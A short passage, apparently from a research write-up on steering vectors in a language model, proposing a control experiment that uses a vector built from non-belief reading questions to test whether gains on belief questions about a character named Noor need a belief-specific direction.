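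The reverse experiment would be more decisive. A researcher could build the vector from correct and incorrect answers to reading questions that don't involve beliefs, and add it while the model answers questions about Noor. If it worked as well as the original vector, the gains on belief questions would not require a direction specific to beliefs.
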